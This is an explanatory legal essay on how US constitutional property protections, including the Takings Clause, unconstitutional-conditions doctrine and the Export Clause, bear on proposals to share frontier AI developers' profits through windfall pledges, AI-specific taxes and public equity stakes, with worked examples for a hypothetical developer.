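# Constitutional protection of property and the redistribution of frontier AI profits

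## The schemes, and what it means to protect property

Constitutional protection of property limits what a government may do to the things people and companies own. It could affect how a state shares out the profits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If those profits become as large as some investors hope, many politicians and a few of the companies' executives want the public to have a share. Whether the constitution allows a state to arrange this depends largely on the form the sharing takes. The same sum can reach the public as a gift, a tax payment, a block of shares or the return on an investment, and lawyers treat these very differently.

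### Five kinds of scheme

Under a voluntary pledge, the company promises in advance to give away part of its profits, usually in cash, but only in years when those profits pass a stated level. A binding pledge is called a windfall clause. Under a cash tax, the company pays the government, normally every year, on whatever base the legislature chooses, whether profit, revenue, or tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). Under a stock tax, the company issues new shares to a public fund on a date set by statute. Existing shareholders bear the cost because each then owns a smaller fraction of the company. With a stake obtained by agreement, the public also receives shares, but the company and the government agree on the timing and terms. In a purchase at market value, the government pays shareholders the going price in cash on the day the shares change hands.

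Most of these had prominent backers in 2026. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called for a tax on tokens, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on the energy that data centres use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly floated a milder version, in which the leading AI companies would give 5% of their equity to US public funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). President Trump has also expressed interest in public stakes, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026).

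In a recent example of voluntary giving, Elon Musk said in October 2026 that he planned to offer one share of SpaceX, the parent of the AI developer xAI, to "every kid in America". Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, valued the gift at about $10.5 billion. The plan is quite different from a windfall clause because Musk would be giving away his own shares, with no profit threshold to meet.

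### Large values, little taxable profit

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on employers who automate work, and five general reforms such as a value-added tax. AI companies are named as payers only for the taxes on data and those on AI companies and products, and one entry in the latter group is public ownership, which few people would call a tax. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) also includes acquiring a public stake among the three broad ways Congress could use its taxing power on AI, along with distributing income more fairly and charging for specific harms. Governments everywhere have difficulty defining the tax base. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026),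 the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked, "What counts as one robot?"

A more basic obstacle is that the profits are mostly still to come. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. Company results from autumn 2026 qualify this point but don't refute it. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Excluding stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' charitable donations, it made money in both quarters. Yet its net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge related to financing agreements, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue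 in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anyone who drafts a profit tax or a profit pledge has to choose among these measures, and the choice can determine whether the company owes anything.

SpaceX is the clearest exception to this pattern. Gerut reported that the company had net income of $4.4 billion in its third quarter, after a loss in the second. It may still not have owed income tax, because taxable income differs from the profit in published accounts, and companies can generally set past losses against later profits. Some of its AI segment's revenue came from leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so the group's profit is a poor guide to what xAI earns from its own models.

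OpenAI is still privately held and does not publish full accounts, so outsiders rely on leaked figures, which disagree. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) put the company's third-quarter operating loss at more than $10.9 billion. Three weeks later, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) put it at $13.5 billion. According to a report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year.

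By contrast, Alphabet, Google's parent, builds frontier models and is already very profitable, largely from other products, so a profit tax would apply to it immediately. Its overall tax bill does not show how much of that profit comes from AI.

The worked examples from here on use an invented developer, the model company. It is worth $1 trillion, divided into 1 billion shares at $1,000 each. It loses $10 billion this year and makes a profit of $200 billion in a later year. For simplicity, every share carries one vote and an equal claim on the profits. The valuation is not unusual, since Anthropic went public in November at about $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore. The loss is similar in size to OpenAI's loss in a single quarter. The $200 billion profit is speculative, at more than eleven times what SpaceX would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

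These figures explain much of the appeal of shares. An ordinary tax on profit raises nothing from the model company this year. At the current federal rate of 21%, it would raise $42 billion in the later year, before any deduction for past losses, if the company ever earns that year's profit. A public fund that received 1% of the existing shares today would hold $10 billion of stock.

### What an owner has

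Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights. The five that matter here are the rights to use a thing, exclude other people from it, take the income it produces, sell it, and control its management. Different people can hold different rights in the same thing. When a landlord lets a flat, for example, the landlord keeps the rent and the right to sell, while the tenant can use the rooms and exclude strangers.

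A company, by design, divides the rights of ownership between itself and its shareholders. The company owns the chips, the cash and the model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up a model), and it decides who may use them. Someone with 100 shares in the model company has no right to run a program in its data centre, but is entitled to a small part of any profit the company pays out, can sell the shares, and has 100 votes in the election of directors. A scheme can therefore take a good deal from shareholders while leaving the company with everything it owns.

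| Scheme | Use and exclusion | Income | Sale | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | No change | Lower in years of very high profit | No change | The promise binds later managers |
| Cash tax | No change | Lower whenever tax is due | No change | No change |
| Stock tax | The company keeps its assets; shareholders cannot refuse a new co-owner | Each old share has a smaller claim | Still possible, at a lower price | Old shareholders have a smaller share of votes if the fund's shares carry them |
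| Stake by agreement | The company keeps its assets and consents to the new co-owner | Smaller claim, unless the government pays full value | Still possible; the price depends on the bargain | Depends on the votes the company grants |
| Purchase at market value | The company keeps its assets | Sellers exchange future income for cash | A forced seller loses the choice of whether and when to sell | The sellers' votes pass to the public |

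The two taxes in the table can divide profit in the same way. Suppose a statute obliges the model company to issue 250 million new shares to a public fund for free. The company now has 1,250 million shares but the same assets, so each share is worth about $800 and the fund owns a fifth of the company. In the year the company makes $200 billion in profit and pays it all out, the fund receives $40 billion and the old shareholders receive $160 billion. A 20% cash tax on that year's profit would produce the same split if there were no other taxes. If investors expected such a tax in every later year, they would also value the shares lower today.

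Unlike a cash tax, the fund's stake still comes with a fifth of the votes and shares that can be sold. The stake also loses value when the company does badly, whereas under a profit tax the government collects money in good years and normally refunds nothing in bad ones. Any court that has to classify a stock tax will find it hard to decide whether those differences justify different legal treatment when the effect on income is so similar.

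In the United States, the states largely define and regulate property rights, according to *Takings Clause*, an entry in the encyclopedia Federalism in America. The votes and transfer rights in a shareholder's bundle, for example, depend on the company's charter and the corporate law of its home state. The federal Constitution then protects rights that state law has largely defined.

### What a property clause does

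A property clause is a constitutional provision that sets conditions on the state's interference with ownership. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution contains two. One bars the federal government from depriving a person of property "without due process of law". Due process requires at least a fair legal procedure. The other, the Takings Clause, reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation" (National Constitution Center, *Fifth Amendment*).

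Those words assume that the government may acquire private property against the owner's wishes, a power called eminent domain. Annenberg Classroom's *Fifth Amendment* presents the clause as balancing owners' rights against the government's right to take property for the public benefit. The clause adds a duty to pay. In the simple case, the government takes a house to widen a road. The Heritage Foundation's *The Takings Clause* contrasts this with less obvious cases, in which the government changes property rights or regulates their use without physically seizing anything. A taking is an acquisition of private property, or an interference equivalent to one, for which the Constitution requires payment.

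Justia's *Just Compensation* quotes the Supreme Court's requirement that the payment be "a full and perfect equivalent for the property taken". In practice this normally means fair market value at the time of the taking. According to the reference site PolicyRisk, it does not cover the owner's personal attachment to the property or knock-on losses. A tenth of the model company, 100 million shares, would cost $100 billion. If the $200 billion year then arrives, the public's tenth of the profit is $20 billion. The former owners have no claim to it, because the price they received already reflected the market's guess about such a year.

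A government that pays full market value for shares redistributes no wealth when it buys them. After a $100 billion purchase, it has $100 billion more in shares and $100 billion less in cash, and the sellers have the reverse. The public gains only if the shares later do better than their price implied, and it loses if they do worse. A duty to pay market value therefore still allows the state to become an owner, but it defeats any scheme that depends on getting the shares for less than they are worth.

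The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so the Takings Clause cannot cover every tax, even though an income tax literally takes private money for public use without compensation. There must be a line between a tax and a taking, and the cash tax and the stock tax both depend on where it falls. In another passage that Justia reproduces, the Supreme Court has explained the clause as a bar on "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens". If only four or five companies had to pay a levy, they could use that phrase to argue against it, whether or not that argument would succeed.

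### Three separate questions

Disputes about these schemes tend to conflate whether the state may adopt them at all, whether it must pay compensation, and whether they would be just.

The first concerns power, meaning the government's legal authority to act. The Takings Clause confines eminent domain to "public use", but this limit is loose. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) the Supreme Court allowed a city to take private homes for an economic development plan, and most states responded with statutes that restrict such takings, as PolicyRisk notes. A fund that holds AI shares for the benefit of all citizens seems at least as public a use as a redevelopment project.

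Settling whether the state has the power to act does not always settle whether it must pay. Owners who claim that the federal government has taken their property seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act. An owner who wins there normally receives money, and the government keeps the property. An investor may therefore be right that a stock tax is a taking and still not get the shares back. If the tax is valid, the government keeps the money and owes no compensation.

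Whether a scheme is just is a moral and political question, and a ruling on whether it is lawful does not settle it. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the "extreme levels of inequality" he expects from AI "justify a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds" (quoted in Roll Call). An opponent might reply that the freedom to own a business is a basic liberty, which a state may limit only to protect other basic liberties. What a court would order does not depend on whether either of them is right about justice.

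Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, objects on other grounds. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down," Rounds told Roll Call, and he predicted that development would move abroad. These effects could follow even from a tax that is lawful and just and requires no compensation.

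## Voluntary commitments and stock given by agreement

A company that gives away its own profit is exercising a right of ownership. The Takings Clause restrains only governments, so a purely private gift of any size cannot breach it. Objections to a voluntary pledge come from shareholders who think the directors are giving away shareholders' money. A constitutional problem arises only if a government pushed the company into giving, which is a real worry about some of the share deals that officials and AI companies discussed in 2026.

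### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) drew up a detailed pledge of this kind. The amount a company owes depends on its annual profit, before income tax and including its subsidiaries, as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The company owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything beyond that. The rates are marginal, as with income tax, so earning more never leaves the company with less. The schedule is an illustration, and its designers expect a final version might look quite different.

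World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the model company's annual profit of $200 billion falls just inside the second bracket. The last column shows what it would owe on a profit of $3 trillion, which no company has come close to making.

| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate | Owed on $200 billion | Owed on $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | $0 | $0 |
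| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $0.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $0 | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | | $0.8 billion (0.4% of profit) | $370.8 billion (12.4% of profit) |

In its $200 billion year, the model company gives away $800 million, compared with $42 billion in corporate tax. If the world economy had grown past $200 trillion by then, the company would owe nothing under the pledge. The clause would raise little for public services if the AI industry were merely very profitable. It is closer to insurance against a much stranger outcome, in which one company's profit exceeds 1% of world output. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits put it above the bottom bracket. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of world output.

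The 1% bracket raises little money, but it has a legal purpose. A company that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

The pledge takes the form of a contract between the company and a "distributor", the body that receives and spends the money. If the distributor promises something in return, such as publicising the company's gifts, this is an ordinary contract. If it promises nothing, the company may still be bound by promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which courts enforce some promises that others could be expected to rely on. American courts have traditionally favoured promises to charities. California and New York are a little stricter and require evidence that someone acted on the promise. Setting up the distributor would probably provide that evidence.

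O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients. The first is a fund run by experts who make grants to the most cost-effective projects for human welfare. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and the third is a fund that applies AI to the United Nations' development goals. All three would work across borders, whereas a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it. This difference is one of the main arguments for a pledge.

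### Shareholders who object

Suppose an investor with 1% of the model company opposes the idea. The investor has no takings claim against the directors, because they are not the government. The available claim is that they breached their fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in the best interests of the company and its shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this claim should fail, at least in Delaware, where a large share of major American companies are incorporated.

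A Delaware statute gives companies the power to donate to charity. If a shareholder challenges a gift, the court applies the business judgment rule and defers to informed directors with no personal interest in the decision, even if the benefit to the company is uncertain or intangible, such as goodwill. The gift must also be reasonable in size, and Delaware courts use the federal limit on corporate charitable deductions, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. Payments under the Windfall Clause could exceed that limit. With world output at $120 trillion, the model company's payment passes 10% of its profit once the profit exceeds about $2.3 trillion.

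A court should judge the promise as it looked on the day the directors signed it. The cost is then the payment multiplied by the chance of ever owing it, discounted for the delay. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this with stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at only $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later produced a pre-tax gain of more than $5.3 billion. The award was probably reasonable when the company made it, even though it looks absurdly generous in hindsight.

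They also estimate the pledge's cost for a company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards, in 2010 dollars. Discounted at 10% a year, the pledge costs about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash. To discount, they multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. The conventional method of dividing by 1.1 gives about $1.1 billion.

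That correction matters less than the assumptions, which date from a time when windfall profits seemed remote. If the model company signed today and had a 1% chance of earning $3 trillion a year, starting in ten years' time, the pledge would cost it about $16 billion. At a 5% chance, the pledge would cost about $79 billion, or nearly 8% of the company's market value. The trillion-dollar market value doesn't rule out a 5% chance, because that chance of such profits would be worth around $640 billion before tax. A board can commit $79 billion, and AI companies risk comparable sums on data centres, but it can no longer defend the pledge as nearly costless.

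The directors would then have to rely on the benefits, for which the evidence is weaker. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. They also expect a pledge to win over customers and make expropriation less likely. They may be right, but it is hard to believe that researchers at a frontier developer would accept anything like a 38% pay cut in exchange for a charitable promise. The comparison with stock options also fails here, because an option pays for the recipient's work, while a charity gives the company mainly goodwill.

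There is also little case law. In the closest Delaware case, the parties disagreed about whether a gift to a museum amounted to 7% of the company's net income or at least 15%, and the court found the gift within the range of reasonableness without settling the figure. But the court was approving a settlement, so its ruling is weak evidence of how a gift of that size would fare if fully contested. *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is less favourable. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a defensive measure at the classified-advertising company Craigslist, holding that directors of a for-profit company may not openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. Directors who sign a pledge would therefore be safer if they recorded a business reason for it.

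Timing helps the company a good deal. Delaware courts normally give shareholders about three years from the wrongful act to sue over a breach of fiduciary duty. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year ship charter signed in 1986 and argued that each payment under the charter was a fresh wrong, but the court disagreed. By the same reasoning, an investor who waits for the model company's first windfall payment will sue too late. Even an investor who sues in time would struggle to stop the payments, because courts are reluctant to cancel the contract rights of an innocent third party, here the distributor. If the investor sues in the first year, the harm is still speculative, which also makes the case difficult.

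A judge might dislike a rule under which every lawsuit comes too early or too late. Still, most of the people who could complain in a windfall year will have bought their shares after the signing, at a price that reflected the pledge, and Delaware generally bars shareholders from suing on the company's behalf over decisions made before they invested. Only those who already held shares when the board signed have a real grievance. A company can avoid most of the trouble by signing early or by putting the pledge to a shareholder vote. It can also become a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

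### Holding the company to its promise

By the time a windfall clause requires large payments, the company that signed it will be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend the distributor in court, or lobby for a law that releases it. To reduce these risks, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide jurisdiction and a good record of enforcement, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would otherwise give the company an advantage in litigation. These measures would help in a normal dispute. They would do little against a company that could bribe or intimidate judges, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that they would.

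A company could also try to avoid paying less openly, by moving profits to a subsidiary, but the contract can count subsidiaries' profits. It could sell its AI to a company that never signed, but the clause would apply to the sale price, which would count as profit. Reinvestment is harder to deal with, because a developer that spends all its revenue on computing power for the next model may report no profit for years while its value climbs. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the accounting rules for later work, partly because they don't want to punish sensible investment. They mention basing payments on market value, which is harder to disguise, but then a company could owe money in a year when it made no profit.

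O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure as a precedent for voluntary commitments. It limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment and reserved the rest for the company's charitable mission. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. Its nonprofit parent received a stake of about 26%, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the change proceed. The charity got something valuable, but the cap disappeared long before it could have diverted any extraordinary profits. A pledge is much weaker than it looks if the company and a friendly recipient can renegotiate it between themselves, so the distributor has to be independent enough to refuse changes.

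If two developers are equally promising but only one has committed to giving away a fifth of its profits above some level, new investors should prefer the other. The proposed remedy is to pay the charity that distributes the money in non-voting shares, and to let the company sell new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim on the windfall. That would protect new investors at the charity's expense, because each round of fundraising could lower the priority of the public's claim. It would be simpler if all the leading developers signed together.

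Critics also ask why a company should choose who distributes what may be hundreds of billions of dollars. Proposed safeguards include elected decision-makers, managers from different countries who must approve grants jointly, and outside "contract plaintiffs" with a right to sue if the fund misuses its money. A tax would give the job to a legislature, which has a better claim to it. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, accept that taxation might be preferable overall and suggest that the pledge could lapse if the combined burden of pledge and tax became too heavy. They argue for a pledge because it needs the consent of only a few companies, whereas a tax needs a political majority. Under either approach, the public receives only money, because the company keeps control of the AI.

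### Shares for the government

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was in early talks with the Trump administration over Altman's plan for each leading AI company to give the public 5% of its equity. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so 5% of the company would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Executives suggested modelling the public fund on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

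The other developers probably did not want this. President Trump's talk of equity had surprised some of them, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. Anthropic had published a paper in favour of giving people capital accounts but, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July. Coverage of the OpenAI talks seems to have stopped after that, and no agreement appears to have been signed by the start of December.

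A deal would need more than agreement between the company and the administration. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted in June that no legal mechanism existed for the plan, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that it would probably take an act of Congress. Even if the administration could accept the shares on its own, only Congress can appropriate federal money, so a fund that paid dividends to citizens would need legislation.

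Corporate law also makes a gift of stock harder to justify than a windfall clause. To give the government 5%, the model company would issue about 52.6 million new shares. Each old share would fall from $1,000 to $950, and the existing shareholders would lose $50 billion. Because this cost is certain and immediate, the directors cannot multiply it by a small probability, as they can with a windfall clause. The usual yardstick of 10% of taxable income doesn't help either, because the company has no taxable income this year. If the company gets nothing of value in return, the gift is waste under Delaware law, and a majority vote of shareholders does not cure that, so the board would need to identify a benefit.

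Intel's benefit was cash. In August 2025 the federal government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios. But the $8.9 billion came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel without asking for shares. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that federal stakes had often come about in this way. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies, according to Fortune (2026).

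Intel's board agreed to the deal, and Intel could have refused and sued for its grants. That makes a takings claim weak, even though shareholders gave up a tenth of the company for money they had expected to receive anyway. Whether the CHIPS Act allowed the government to demand shares is a separate question of statutory law.

OpenAI had no comparable grant to collect, but it did have a product waiting for approval. The White House had recently asked it to restrict the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners, and Anthropic had been unable to deploy some of its Claude models until the government lifted export controls, as NBC Palm Springs reported. One investor in both companies told Axios that the stake looked like a "political move" to gain favour. None of this proves that anyone demanded shares in exchange for permission, and Altman had been interested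 in a public wealth fund for some time. Still, the benefit to the company is awkward to describe, because a convincing explanation to shareholders, that the company gave up $50 billion and got its models released, also makes the gift look like payment for a permit.

### When agreement stops being voluntary

The Supreme Court has considered what a government may demand in exchange for a permit in three cases about land. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk along their part of the beach. The commission said the new house would block the view of the sea from the road, but a path behind the house would not restore that view. The Court held that a condition must have an "essential nexus" with the harm that would justify refusing the permit. Without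 that link, the state was using the permit to obtain an easement without paying for it.

*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on the size of such demands. The owner of a plumbing supply shop wanted to expand, and the city demanded land for flood control and a cycle path. Both demands had some connection with the project, since a bigger shop would increase water run-off and traffic. But the Court ruled against the city because it had not shown "rough proportionality" between the demands and the effects of this particular expansion.

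In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner did not get a permit because he refused the conditions, one option being to pay for work on public wetlands several miles away. The Court held that the same two tests apply to demands for money, and that they apply even if the owner refuses. It also said that ordinary taxes and user fees are not takings, so the decision does not make every tax an unlawful condition. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the Court confirmed that legislatures are not exempt from these tests.

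Suppose a federal agency has lawful power to delay the AI company's new model because the model might help people carry out cyberattacks, and officials offer to approve the release in return for 5% of the company's shares. The demand would fail the *Nollan* test because public ownership of the shares does nothing to prevent a cyberattack. A demand that the company pay for security testing would pass the test, and the argument would then be about the amount.

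The harder issue is whether a court would apply the test at all. These cases all concern land, and in *Koontz* the Court relied on the fact that the payment burdened a specific parcel. The Court reached different results in two relevant cases about other kinds of property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it treated permission to sell pesticides as a benefit that the government could grant in exchange for the maker's safety data, including trade secrets. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to treat permission to sell raisins in the same way, noting that raisins are not dangerous as pesticides are, and held that the government had to pay for the share of the crop it demanded from growers.

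A frontier model with serious hacking ability is more like the pesticide, so the government has a good argument that release is a privilege. But Monsanto gave the government information about the hazard itself. A block of shares has no such connection with the danger, so even the precedent most helpful to the government does not fit this demand very well.

Even a strong claim may be worth little to the company. If it refuses and the agency blocks the release, the government has not acquired any property, and *Koontz* left open what damages an owner can recover then. If it accepts, it has signed an agreement and may have to prove that it had no real choice. Litigation would take years, and the model would be obsolete by then.

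In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD made a bargain of this kind, agreeing to give the federal government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licences. The more obvious constitutional objection rests on the Export Clause rather than the Takings Clause. The Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court applied it to a harbour charge that the government defended as a fee for services. The charge depended on the cargo's value rather than the exporter's use of the harbour, so the Court called it a tax and struck it down for exports. A 15% share of revenue has the same defect, because it depends on the value of the chips sold and not on any service the exporter uses. Congress has also forbidden the government to charge fees for considering export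 licence applications.

The government has two serious replies. The first is that the companies agreed to pay, so there was no tax. But the Export Clause limits federal power, and it is unclear whether an exporter can waive it. The second is that the chips are made in Taiwan, and if they are shipped from there to China, they are not exported from any American state. An AI developer that sold foreign customers online access to its models would face a further difficulty, because the clause protects "articles" and online access may not count as one.

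Nvidia said later in August 2025 that the government had not yet published a rule to put the 15% arrangement into effect. In January 2026 the administration turned to a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States before going to customers abroad. The Export Clause does not cover import duties, so the tariff avoids the most direct objection to the 15% arrangement. Nvidia and AMD would have been the natural plaintiffs in a challenge to that arrangement, but both wanted the licences.

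## Testing a cash tax: when a tax becomes a taking

A government that taxes AI companies in cash avoids most of the trouble of bargaining for shares or licence fees, because it doesn't need anyone's consent or have to explain what the company gets in return. American courts almost never treat such a tax as a taking. The basic reason, according to Kades (2002) in *Drawing the Line Between Takings and Taxation*, is that if the Takings Clause covered taxes, the government would have to hand back everything it collected.

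Judges therefore treat taxes and seizures of property in nearly opposite ways, a contrast that Suggs (2022) draws from two U.S. Supreme Court decisions. In *McCray v. United States* (1904), the Court upheld a tax on margarine coloured to look like butter and refused to void it for being too high. In *Horne*, the raisin case, the Court held that the government owes compensation when it appropriates property, whether land or crops. The model company would have a very strong claim if the government seized $1 billion worth of its chips, but almost none if it collected $1 billion in tax.

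It may still have some claim, because the Court has said for more than a century that a so-called tax could be so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation. How close an AI-specific tax comes to that depends on whether it is really a tax, whether its rate is a problem, whether it applies retroactively, and whether one industry can be taxed alone. Each question has its own line of cases, though no single judgment lists all four.

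### What separates a tax from a taking

Glogower (2024), in *The Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power*, finds no clear definition in the case law but identifies three signs that a charge is closer to a taking, all of which concern how narrowly the government has targeted the charge.

One sign of whether a levy is a tax or a taking is the number of people who pay it. A typical taking falls on a single owner, while a tax falls on a broad group with something in common. By this measure, the ordinary tax on corporate profits is plainly a tax, while a statute that ordered the model company, by name, to pay $42 billion would look much more like a taking. A levy on every developer with AI revenue above some threshold falls between the two, because it is a general rule that could apply to any company, but perhaps only five would pay it.

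Another sign of a taking is that the charge targets specific property, as the payment in *Koontz* did. A tax on AI revenue doesn't, because it applies regardless of which data centre or model earned the money. This sign is weak evidence on its own, since an ordinary property tax also attaches to a particular house and isn't considered a taking.

The last sign of a taking is a narrow purpose. The government takes a strip of land to build a road, but it normally spends tax revenue on general public needs. This sign too has many exceptions. Federal fuel taxes pay for highways and payroll taxes pay for Social Security, and courts treat both as taxes. A charge that shows all three signs should worry a drafter, but one alone will rarely matter.

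The name Congress gives a charge matters less than any of this. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court upheld the charge for going without health insurance as a tax, even though Congress had called it a penalty.

Kades starts from Massey's (1996) example of a 100% income tax that applies only to Bill Gates. Almost everyone would call that a taking, so calling something a tax cannot completely exempt it from the Takings Clause. Nineteenth-century courts were more willing than modern ones to accept this, and often said that an unfairly divided tax could violate the Clause. But a test strict enough to treat the tax on Gates as a taking might also treat the progressive income tax as one, because it charges higher rates on higher incomes. Kades's solution is the "continuous burden principle", under which there should be no large jump in burden between one taxpayer and the next when they are ranked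 by how much they bear. A progressive income tax satisfies this principle because its burden rises gradually, but the tax on Gates violates it by jumping from zero to 100% of income.

Suppose Congress added a 30% tax on AI profits to the existing 21% corporate tax. In its $200 billion year, the model company would pay $102 billion, while an equally profitable oil company would pay $42 billion. If no company paid a rate between 21% and 51%, the jump would be large. Congress could shrink it by making the extra tax rise with a developer's size, from 1% for the smallest to 30% for the largest. With only a handful of payers, though, the gaps between their rates would still be noticeable.

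The principle is a scholar's proposal, and courts don't decide cases by it. It also leaves open how large a jump is too large. Still, it makes the complaint that a law "singles out" somebody more precise, and a tax that follows it will be easier to defend.

Kades also mentions that a tax law naming its payers could be challenged as a bill of attainder, meaning a law that punishes named people, or an easily identified group, without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws, and the Supreme Court has counted confiscation of property as punishment. Courts have not settled whether companies can rely on this ban, but Congress can avoid the argument by describing the taxed activity and leaving out the names.

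### How high the rate can go

In the leading case on tax rates, Frank Brushaber, a shareholder in the Union Pacific Railroad, sued to stop the company from paying the federal income tax of 1913. The tax exempted the first $3,000 of a single person's income and charged higher rates on incomes above $20,000. Brushaber argued that a tax that varied with wealth deprived people of property without due process of law.

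In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific Railroad* (1916), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument and almost every other one that Brushaber's lawyers raised. It reasoned that the Constitution does not give Congress a power to tax in one clause and cancel it in another. But it allowed for an extreme case in which Congress acted so arbitrarily that the supposed tax was really "a confiscation of property". It added that a tax whose classifications had no basis and whose effects were grossly unequal could lead to the same conclusion.

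*Brushaber* is therefore good authority for progressive rates, but it is little help in judging very high ones, because the top rate in 1913 was 7%. A case about margarine is more useful for judging very high rates.

In 1931 Washington State taxed butter substitutes at 15 cents a pound, which obviously benefited its dairy farmers. The Magnano company, which had made good money there from a margarine called Nucoa, stopped selling it in the state and sued, arguing that the tax made the business impossible. In *A. Magnano Co. v. Hamilton* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court was willing to assume that this was true, but upheld the tax. It reasoned that nobody would have thought of challenging a tax of five cents, so the dispute was only about the amount, and that courts have no authority to decide when a tax is too high because voters can elect other legislators if they dislike it.

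The Court also quoted its earlier decision about a tax on Alaskan fish oil, which had held that a tax that destroys a business "would not be made invalid or require compensation upon that ground alone". So an AI company that claims a tax is a taking would have to prove more than that the tax will ruin it.

A company might try to distinguish *Magnano* because the Washington tax did not apply to margarine sold outside the state, while a federal tax on AI would leave no untaxed American market. But the Court in *Magnano* relied on *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869), which upheld a 10% federal tax on the notes of state banks that drove them out of circulation nationwide.

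*Magnano* has its own exception for a tax that is a "mere disguise" for a power the legislature lacks. The Court had found such a disguise in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922). Congress had heavily taxed businesses that employed children, at a time when the Court did not allow it to ban child labour directly. The Court held that the charge was a penalty for breaking a rule. This exception would do little to help an AI company today, because Congress now has wide power to regulate national commerce. If a court decided that a tax on AI was really a regulation, Congress would probably have had the power to enact it.

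So a 60% tax on AI profits would very likely survive, and it would be hard to find a precedent against one of 90%.

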